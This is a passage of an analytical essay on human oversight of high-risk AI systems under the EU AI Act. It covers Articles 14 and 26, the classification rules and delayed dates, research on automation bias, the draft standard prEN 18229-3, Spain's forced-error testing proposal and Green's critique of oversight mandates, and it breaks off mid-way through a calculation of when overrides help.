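# Human oversight under the EU AI Act: can it be made to work for specialised systems?

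## What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places light duties or none on most others. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which are defined by the risk they pose to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One of those requirements is human oversight. People who understand the system must be able to supervise it while it is in use, and to question, override or stop it. Article 14 sets out this duty in general terms, so software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and software that scores applicants for welfare benefits must give their overseers the same five abilities.

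A radiologist has the image, years of practice in reading such images and, for some patients, a biopsy that later shows whether she or the system was right. A caseworker in a welfare office has a number that summarises a stranger's file, and if the office wrongly turns the applicant away, it may never find out. It is unclear whether the same legal wording can be useful in both settings, and some critics doubt that it achieves much in either. As summarised in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), they worry that people are poor supervisors of machines and that the requirement may mostly serve to legitimise imperfect systems.

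### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text, including the amendments of July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires developers to build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them "effectively" during use. The article does not define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. On this wording, oversight matters most for risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been met. It is therefore required in addition to good data, testing and accuracy.

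Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider (the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market) builds some measures into the system, where that is technically feasible. It identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. A system may need one or both kinds.

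Paragraph 4 contains the five abilities. The system must reach the deployer in a state that enables overseers:

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide not to use the system in a given situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
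- (e) to intervene in its operation, or to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The paragraph requires only that overseers have these abilities. Its wording allows for an overseer who can override the system but never does, whether she agrees with every output or has stopped looking.

The Act requires overseers to have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button makes sense for a factory robot, but a welfare score that appears once in an applicant's file involves no running process to stop, so the power to disregard the score matters far more. Sterz and colleagues conclude that not every item on the list will apply in full to every system, and that someone has to work out case by case which ones do. They consider this flexibility useful but note that it creates legal uncertainty. They are more critical of the list itself, which combines a very concrete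 demand (the stop button) with a very vague one (understanding the system's limits) and looks to them like a loose collection of things that seemed useful during the negotiations. Technical standards, most of them still in preparation, should reduce the uncertainty, but courts will ultimately decide what "effectively" means.

Only paragraph 5 singles out a kind of system: it adds a check by two people for certain face-recognition and other biometric matches.

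### The company, the office and the caseworker

Article 14 sets requirements for the product, and Article 26 sets the matching duty for the deployers who use it. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Suppose a software company builds a tool that estimates whether applicants qualify for housing benefit, and a city buys it. The company is the provider. It might design the tool to show the facts behind each estimate, warn when an application looks unlike the cases it was tested on, and include a button for recording a different result. It might also identify a measure that only the city can carry out, such as having caseworkers read the file before they see the estimate.

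The city is the deployer. It must choose the caseworkers, train them and give them real authority to depart from the estimate. It must also follow the company's instructions, ensure that any input data under its control are relevant and representative, monitor how the tool performs, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. It must tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. If the city has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the company and the supervising authority, and suspend use.

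The caseworker has no duties under either article. If she approves forty estimates an hour without reading a file, any breach is the city's or the company's. Neither article caps her caseload or sets a minimum time per case, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but a regulator or a court would have to confirm that reading.

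An organisation's role can also change. A city that turned a general-purpose chatbot into a benefits-eligibility tool would itself become a provider, with the provider's much heavier duties.

### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

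The first route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU laws on products such as machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A mammogram reader that needs this kind of assessment as a medical device is high-risk by this route. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, where the 2024 Act placed medical devices. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and Article 14 is not one of them.

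The second route is a closed list of uses in Annex III, covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes assessing whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits and scoring a person's creditworthiness.

For Annex III systems, though not for Annex I products, the Act provides a way out, which the Commission calls a filter. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system does only one of four things:

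- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it compares finished human decisions with earlier patterns;
- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or economic situation.

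Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by adding a review step and arguing that a person now makes the decision. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) correctly states in a heading that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption, but human involvement can still matter. Whether a use falls under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose alone. A reviewer does not change that purpose, and so "has no effect" on this step. At the filter, the Commission does allow the type and degree of human involvement to count, but only as evidence that the machine's own task really is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished human work. For systems that compare past decisions, human review is part of the test, because the comparison may lead to a changed decision only after a review that is "meaningful and comprehensive".

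The draft uses public benefits to illustrate which tools count as preparatory. A tool that shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may qualify, but one that recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case may not. A welfare score that evaluates an applicant's circumstances from personal data would also fail under the profiling rule. The Commission seems right that the mere presence of a reviewer should not take a system out of the high-risk class, because that would also remove the legal duty to make the reviewer's work effective.

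These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates and lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

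Older systems stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify which of the Act's duties may be limited for Annex I products, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Depending on what the Commission specifies, the duty on a mammogram reader could be narrower than Article 14 alone suggests.

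### In the loop, on the loop, and Article 22

Writers on oversight often confuse "human in the loop" with "human on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until the person acts. A system with a human on the loop carries on by itself while the person monitors it and can step in. For example, a computer that acts once its operator approves has a human in the loop. If it instead acts unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds, the human is on the loop, even if the two jobs feel much the same to the operator.

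The same person can be in the loop for some of a system's functions and on the loop for others. If a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route, the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or monitor as it happens, but somebody can set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count this "anticipatory" control as a third way of being on the loop, alongside live monitoring and later review.

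In Baum and Laux's view, an overseer belongs on the loop, watching a process from outside with the preparation and the means to correct it. The radiologist and the caseworker don't fit this description easily, and neither does a judge who weighs a risk score before ruling on parole. If they make the decision themselves, they are part of the process they are supposed to check. Baum and Laux accept that one person may both decide and oversee, but treat this as a design problem. One remedy is a second layer of oversight, in which somebody else reviews the pattern of decisions over time. Another is a system that shows the decision-maker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

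They do not present this as an interpretation of the Act, and Article 14 does not make this distinction. Its item on automation bias mentions in particular systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, where the decision-maker and the overseer will often be the same person.

Automation bias is the main reason why a person's presence is little evidence of effective oversight. It means accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, since it is then rational to pay attention to other things, and people become careless after a long run without mishaps. A score can also act as an anchor, so that a judge who has seen a "high risk" label tends to notice the facts that fit it. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain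 aware of the bias, which is a modest demand, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. People also make the opposite error of overriding correct outputs.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions based on the person's explicit consent. A decision is solely automated when no human takes a meaningful part in it, and the Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision. Article 22 therefore doesn't apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, whereas adding a person under the AI Act changes neither the system's classification nor the duty to make the oversight effective. Article 22 also gives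 a right to the individual, while Article 14 of the AI Act sets a requirement for the product.

Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22 seems to require, because a clerk who clicks "approve" all day could satisfy the article's bare wording. The difference is smaller if human involvement must be "meaningful", because the clerk then fails Article 22 too. On either reading, someone has to define what distinguishes the clerk from a real overseer.

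### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, start from Article 14's aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer can change the outcome. How much power she needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, does not count.

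An overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see that something is going wrong and which action would help. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it must extend beyond the system's output. Sterz and colleagues find a gap here in Article 14(4), which requires that overseers be able to interpret the output but does not mention the input. A caseworker may understand a score perfectly and still miss a mistake because she does not know that the tool used last year's income.

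The third condition is self-control, which means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. If watching over a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even with an excellent overseer and a working stop button.

Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour blatantly fails this condition. More ordinary failures come from the job itself. A hiring manager whose task is to find the best candidates may be reluctant to correct the system's unfairness if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who must file a report on every override may decide to let a doubtful output stand.

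The first three conditions together are roughly what philosophers require for someone to be morally responsible for an outcome. The paper's short formula is therefore that effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An uncomfortable consequence for deployers is that an overseer who lacks the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever her job title.

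The conditions correspond to the Act unevenly:

| Condition | What to ask about the overseer | Nearest provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can she change the outcome in practice? | Article 14(4)(d) and (e); "authority" in Article 26 |
| Epistemic access | Does she know enough to spot an error and choose a remedy? | Article 14(4)(a) and (c), partly (b); "competence" and "training" in Article 26 |
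| Self-control | Can she stay attentive and act on her own judgement? | Article 14(4)(d) and (e), partly (b) |
| Fitting intentions | Does she want to reduce the risk, and does her job allow her to? | Almost none |

It is unsurprising that the last row is nearly blank, since laws of this kind regulate conduct rather than motives. Good design may still help a little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions, drawing on workshops and on research into what makes work satisfying. It suggests that a motivating job makes good intentions more likely, though such a job cannot stop someone who means harm.

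Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep their conditions vague. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, take "effective" to mean effective enough for the setting, and leave open how much is enough. Their argument is also conceptual, with no experiment to show that overseers who meet the conditions catch more errors. The four conditions are therefore more useful for identifying bad oversight than for certifying good oversight. A caseworker whose manager reverses all her overrides fails the first condition, and training cannot fix that. A caseworker who has the authority, the file, twenty quiet minutes and the intention to get it right may still miss the error, and only measurement can show how often that happens.

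## The draft standard and guidance meant to make Article 14 concrete

Article 14 does not define how to measure its key terms, "effectively", "properly understand" and "commensurate". The Act does not specify what share of errors an effective overseer must catch, how to test her understanding, or how to decide how much more oversight a riskier system needs.

The provider also has to design for workplaces it does not run. Suppose two cities buy the same housing-benefit tool. One gives its caseworkers twenty minutes per file and the other gives them ninety seconds. Even with the same screens, warnings and instructions, oversight may work in the first city and fail in the second.

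In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) examined the Commission's original proposal by asking what people must oversee, when, and who must do it. For the housing tool, each question has several reasonable answers. People could oversee a single estimate or a year's pattern of estimates. A caseworker can check before the decision goes out, and an auditor can check afterwards. Enqvist thought the proposal placed too much trust in providers to settle these questions. The concern still applies because the final Act also has the provider identify the oversight measures before sale.

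Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two opposite results of this vagueness. A small company without a compliance department may give up on a useful system because it cannot tell whether its oversight is good enough. A less scrupulous company can declare almost any arrangement compliant, because it can later defend whatever it did as the best option available.

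### A duty to make people aware

Awareness of automation bias is the oddest of the five abilities in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in the legislative history for why it names only this one. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament had called for training and safe design "to overcome such automation bias". The final wording asks only for awareness and does not oblige anyone to prevent the bias. Even specialists can confuse awareness with prevention. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German technology association VDE, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure.

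Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that many providers will try to meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and the purpose of making people aware of a bias is to make the bias rarer. The word "effective" means nothing if nobody checks whether the warning changed anything. They conclude that providers must take measures that actually reduce over-reliance. This is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, but it requires interpreting the words "enabled" and "aware" broadly. Because the duty does not apply yet, no court has had to decide whether a warning is enough.

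The duty also doesn't match the causes of the bias. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, conscientiousness, whether people must answer for their decisions, and how a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the city controls nearly everything else, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap by interpreting the "competence" and "training" that overseers need to include awareness of automation bias, because Article 14 names it explicitly. That interpretation would cover a city that never told its caseworkers about the bias. It is less certain to cover a city that told them and then gave them ninety seconds per file, since a lighter caseload reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

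Proving a breach would be difficult. A caseworker who approved one wrong estimate may have read the whole file and made the same mistake independently. Showing bias normally requires evidence from many decisions, and preferably an experiment, which is expensive to run afterwards. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the records. Time stamps showing forty approvals an hour would be stronger evidence than any single approval.

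The expert would also need to know which decisions were right. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider promises that its tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool misses the target, though selecting one more woman would have met it. An overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in that, because the provider's threshold does not bind her and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether she trusted the tool too much or judged the case correctly.

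Pushing overseers towards suspicion has drawbacks too. A provider worried about liability could fill the screen with warnings about its own tool, so that staff override it more often. Rejecting correct outputs would then harm the deployer and the applicants. Some people already distrust algorithms that outperform humans. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Article 14 does not mention it.

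Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases and binding deployers as well as providers. Such a clause would let the rules keep up with new findings in psychology. But it would also make a legal duty depend on research that, by their own account, has not settled what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI or how to correct it.

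### The draft European standard

Harmonised standards are meant to make the Act's vague wording concrete. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee on AI, made up of national delegations, drafts it. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to demonstrate that they meet the requirements.

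The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, with "pr" meaning it is not yet final. It became a separate document only recently. In February 2026, VDE still described Part 1 of the series as covering logging, transparency and oversight. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), listed a Part 3 on transparency and oversight together. By July, each subject had its own part, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body.

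The draft went to public enquiry in the summer, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The British body released it for comment on 30 July, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German body released it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The enquiry for a related standard, on quality management, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and by July Luxembourg's overview listed the standard as published. If the oversight standard moved equally fast, it would be ready around April 2027, eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. Heavy criticism during its enquiry could delay it by much of that time.

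Once the standard is published, the Commission can cite it only after verifying that it satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, as the European Ombudsman has stressed.

On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for oversight in particular because deciding how much human attention a welfare claim deserves is as much a political choice as a technical one. Readers must also pay for the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20.

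However, the DIN contents list is public, and it shows how the draft approaches the problem but not what thresholds it sets. The main clause starts from risk management. A provider identifies risk scenarios and then considers a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to act before the harm occurs. This is a promising way to make "commensurate" more specific. A caseworker can take a day to deal with a wrong benefits estimate, but an operator may have only minutes to deal with a fault in a water network.

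Software that balances an electricity grid may have to respond within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to press a stop button before a fault does damage. The draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters accept that such systems exist. The important question is what the provider must do instead. It might have to set strict limits in advance, add an automatic shutdown, or keep the system off the market, and these are very different burdens. The next two clauses deal with "overload and conflict" and with reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. Overload matters because an overseer with two hundred alarms on her screen cannot use the powers listed in Article 14 well, even if she has all of them.

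The draft then divides oversight measures into three kinds:

- **Retrospective review.** Somebody examines outputs after the event. A benefits office might recheck a sample of last month's refusals, which could reveal that the tool mishandles self-employed applicants. For the people already refused, this helps only if the office can still correct the decision.
- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system, or a separate monitor, calls a person when something looks wrong. This saves attention, but the overseer will probably miss any error that raises no alert.
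- **Continuous monitoring.** A person watches the system while it runs, as in a control room. She can catch problems that nobody anticipated, provided that she can stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens.

Naming all three is useful because a provider must then say which one it relies on. For example, a company whose promised "human oversight" consists of a quarterly audit would have to state that in writing.

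Further clauses concern measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. One is headed "limitations on residual risk", which suggests that a provider may not supply a dangerous product and rely only on the deployer to watch it carefully. If the clause works that way, it addresses part of Enqvist's complaint.

The other part remains, because the draft's official scope, in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, primarily covers providers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft could still influence the deployer's workplace indirectly through its section on instructions for use, since Article 26 obliges deployers to follow those instructions. A provider could therefore write that caseworkers need at least ten minutes per file, and a city that allowed ninety seconds would be in breach. But a provider that demands ten minutes may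 lose the contract to a rival that demands two, unless the standard requires both to justify the figure.

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of the Act and towards what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted. It must be short, though, because both clauses and the next subject begin on page 21. The general text can therefore hardly contain a detailed test procedure. The clauses on biometric identification, by contrast, take up about two pages.

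The draft also separates four functions that an overseer may need. In ordinary usage, a caseworker disregards an estimate if she decides without it, overrides it if she enters a different result, and reverses it if she undoes something that has already taken effect. A tool that lets staff change an estimate before a payment goes out, but not correct it afterwards, allows overriding but not reversal. The fourth function is bringing a running system into a safe state, which may not mean switching it off, since that can be dangerous when someone depends on the machine.

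The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing their own guidance on overseeing AI, and the German enquiry on it ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It will give companies that sell worldwide a second document to consider, but it would recommend practices without setting requirements.

### Checking documents or testing people

A standard can require that certain arrangements exist or that they work. Langer and colleagues treat these as two ends of a range, from a checklist to an experiment. An auditor using the checklist confirms that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. In the experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs they notice and correct.

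The checklist is easy to carry out, but an office can pass it while its staff approve everything. The experiment tests whether oversight works, but it needs people trained in psychological research, its results may not carry over to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. A software update or a change of staff could invalidate last year's result. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. I would be wary of that trigger, since a bad system can also get a clear answer from the checklist.

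Current practice relies mostly on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and classifies each as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures performance. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. An assessor following this scheme would test the software under extreme loads and confirm that a person can take over from it, but would not measure whether that person notices when she should take over.

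Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has made the most concrete proposal for such a measurement. Its guide (AESIA, 2025), dated 10 December, grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with officials and experts. The guide is not binding, and AESIA presents it as help for the period before the harmonised standards arrive. It gives practical measures for each paragraph of Article 14 and lists the documents that the provider and the deployer should keep. It illustrates these with two invented cases, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes amounts of financial aid for families.

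To address automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, a function built by the provider that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The mode works only in a test environment, because planted errors in live use could harm someone, and it uses data and cases like the real ones. The deployer runs the test before launch and can repeat it as training. In the family-aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

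This gives an office a way to observe awareness. But the guide does not set a number of planted errors, a pass mark or a schedule for repeating the test, and all three matter. If an office plants 20 errors among 400 test cases and its staff catch 16, the catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The office should also count the correct outputs that staff reject. Say they wrongly change 38 of the 380 correct proposals, or 10%. If the live system is wrong in 1% of cases, then among 10,000 families the staff would correct 80 of the 100 errors and spoil 990 good proposals. Reporting only the 80% would make the oversight look effective even though it made the results much worse. People who know they are being tested probably also look harder than usual, so the result is better read as an upper limit on their vigilance.

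AESIA also takes a firmer position than the Act on when a person should be involved. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions to make, and advises against relying on review after the system has acted, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. The draft standard includes retrospective review among its recognised measures. The two can be reconciled if this review only supplements prior approval. But approving every case at high volume tends to make people click through automatically, so AESIA's preference is safe only if the deployer provides enough staff. The guide also recommends logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, which would let an office measure how often its staff depart from the system's proposals.

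### One rule for every sector, or one for each

According to its scope statement, the draft standard is not specific to any sector. Aviation, by contrast, takes a sector-specific approach. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists aviation among the product regimes in Annex I, but aviation is one of those to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules on AI. The details come largely from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft.

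EASA classifies AI by how the system and the person share the work. At level 1 the system assists, for example by suggesting a diversion airport while the pilot decides. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which has two forms. In cooperation, the system performs tasks assigned to it in advance and serves the pilot's goal. In collaboration, the pilot and system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the system decides and acts with little or no human supervision. EASA's 2024 guidance covers the first two levels. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step towards writing such requirements into aviation's rules.

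This approach is attractive because the level already indicates what the person must be able to do. A pilot who receives a suggestion needs to judge it, and one who shares tasks with the system also needs to know, at every moment, which of them is doing what. Aviation regulators can quantify reaction times because the field has simulators for testing these abilities, licensed pilots whose training the regulator controls, and long experience of investigating accidents. Research on oversight also supports specialisation. Langer and colleagues point out that watching an autonomous vehicle demands sustained vigilance, while overseers in hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias may be a minor problem in some settings, where other biases do more damage.

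The best argument for general rules is that many of the people most exposed to AI have no sector regulator like EASA to protect them. No agency licenses caseworkers to use a benefits score or investigates when the score wrongly cuts off a family's income. If oversight duties had to wait for sector rules, the fields with the weakest safety regulation would get them last. Researchers have also found automation bias in medicine, the military, recruitment and public administration, so each field doesn't have to invent its own basic precautions. General rules would also let a company that sells both hiring software and credit scores build one way of recording overrides instead of two.

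The two routes are good at different things, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A general standard can require every provider to state how long a person has to react, test overseers with planted errors, and publish how often they catch the errors and how often they override the system by mistake. But it cannot sensibly set one pass mark for both a grid operator and a benefits caseworker, so someone who knows the work has to set each one. In aviation it is clear who would do this, but for a housing-benefit tool it would currently be the company selling it and the city that wants to clear its backlog.

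## The argument that oversight mandates fail

Article 14, the draft standard and the Spanish guide all assume that people can catch a system's mistakes if they have suitable screens, training and time. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded that most of the evidence is against this assumption. He criticises oversight mandates, which are laws or policies that let an organisation use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. By oversight he means human judgement at the moment of an individual decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. He treats audits and public hearings separately, and thinks governments should rely on such measures first.

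### Forty-one policies and three approaches

Green collected 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten papers on two notably controversial kinds of American tool. One kind predicts reoffending for the criminal courts. The other is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of neglect to investigate. To find the documents, he searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, read academic work and news stories, and looked for manuals from the vendors and agencies behind the tools. He then sorted the documents by the central principle each one sets for human involvement.

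| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress human discretion | 14, including all ten papers on the American tools | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7, mostly guidance | Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition |

These counts describe only the documents he collected. Eleven of the 20 restrictions are the GDPR, its companion directive for the police, and national laws in eight member states and the United Kingdom, so they largely repeat one rule. The discretion group is as large as it is because he searched for papers on two disputed kinds of tool. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites the survey for "over forty" policies in the United States, but only about a third of the documents are American.

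The seven documents in the last group, which include the Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act, come closest to the Act. None defines "meaningful" precisely. Together they suggest that the overseer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on its output. Article 14 contains versions of all three requirements.

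Outside the EU, the mandates have since diverged. Canada's directive, in the 2021 version that Green surveyed, requires specific points for human intervention in federal decisions with high or very high impact, and a person must make the final decision. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's restriction when it left the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations take most significant decisions by machine alone if the people affected can contest them and obtain human intervention. American rules are piecemeal. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to provide human oversight of high-impact AI, Washington State's law covers face recognition, and Michigan promised in a 2017 court settlement to involve a person in every finding of unemployment fraud.

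### The first flaw: people cannot do what the mandates ask

Of the three approaches Green examines, restrictions on solely automated decisions are the least demanding. In courts and child welfare, algorithms usually advise a person who already makes the final decision, so these laws do not cover many of the systems that anger the public. Where they do apply, an agency can satisfy the wording by having a clerk click "approve". Most of the 20 also let people request human review after the machine has decided. This puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right and may wait months for a remedy. The British reform depends heavily on this kind of review.

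Discretion requires more of the overseer, and Green draws on psychology to identify two problems, automation bias and poor judgement about when to override. In experiments, algorithmic advice often makes human predictions more accurate on average, but people mostly depart from it at the wrong moments. He finds the same pattern outside the laboratory, in police officers in London and Detroit who trusted false face matches and in American judges who overrode recommendations mainly to detain people. He reports one exception, the Allegheny staff, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

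Green argues that these problems persist under "meaningful" oversight, which is meant to solve them by giving overseers the power to override, explanations of the algorithm's output, and training. Overseers in courts already have the power to override, and they tend to use it badly. In the studies he cites, explanations have not helped people use algorithms better, and some made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Even people who do not simply defer to a risk score start to give risk more weight than other considerations, apparently without noticing.

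Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Her first irony, as restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The machine takes over the routine work, so the operator has to handle rare emergencies with less practice. Green applies this idea to agencies that buy a score because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

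This last step is weaker than it seems. A caseworker who predicts worse than a tool overall can still improve on it if she has information that the tool lacks, for example that the applicant lost his job last week. But she has to recognise the cases in which her information is better and accept the tool's output in the others. Green's review is also narrative, so it doesn't pool the results of the many studies it cites, and much of the evidence comes from laypeople in online experiments, who lack a caseworker's experience and access to the file. Green accepts that how well human oversight can work is an open empirical question. One promising technique is to make people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

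### When an override does more harm than good

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Its overseer corrects a share *h* of the errors, but she also turns a share *f* of the right outputs into wrong ones. The accuracy of the final decisions then changes by:

*e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first term is the share of all cases she corrects, and the second is the share she spoils. For example, a housing-benefit tool might err in 5% of cases, while a caseworker corrects 60% of the errors and spoils only 4% of the right outputs. Among 10,000 applications, she corrects 300 of the 500 errors, which is 3.0% of all cases. But she also spoils 380 of the 9,500 right outputs, which is 3.8% of all cases. The office ends up with 580 wrong decisions, where the tool alone would have made 500.

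To break even, the ratio of *h* to *f* must equal the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. With a 5% error rate that ratio is 19, so the caseworker has to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. The requirement rises steeply as systems improve:

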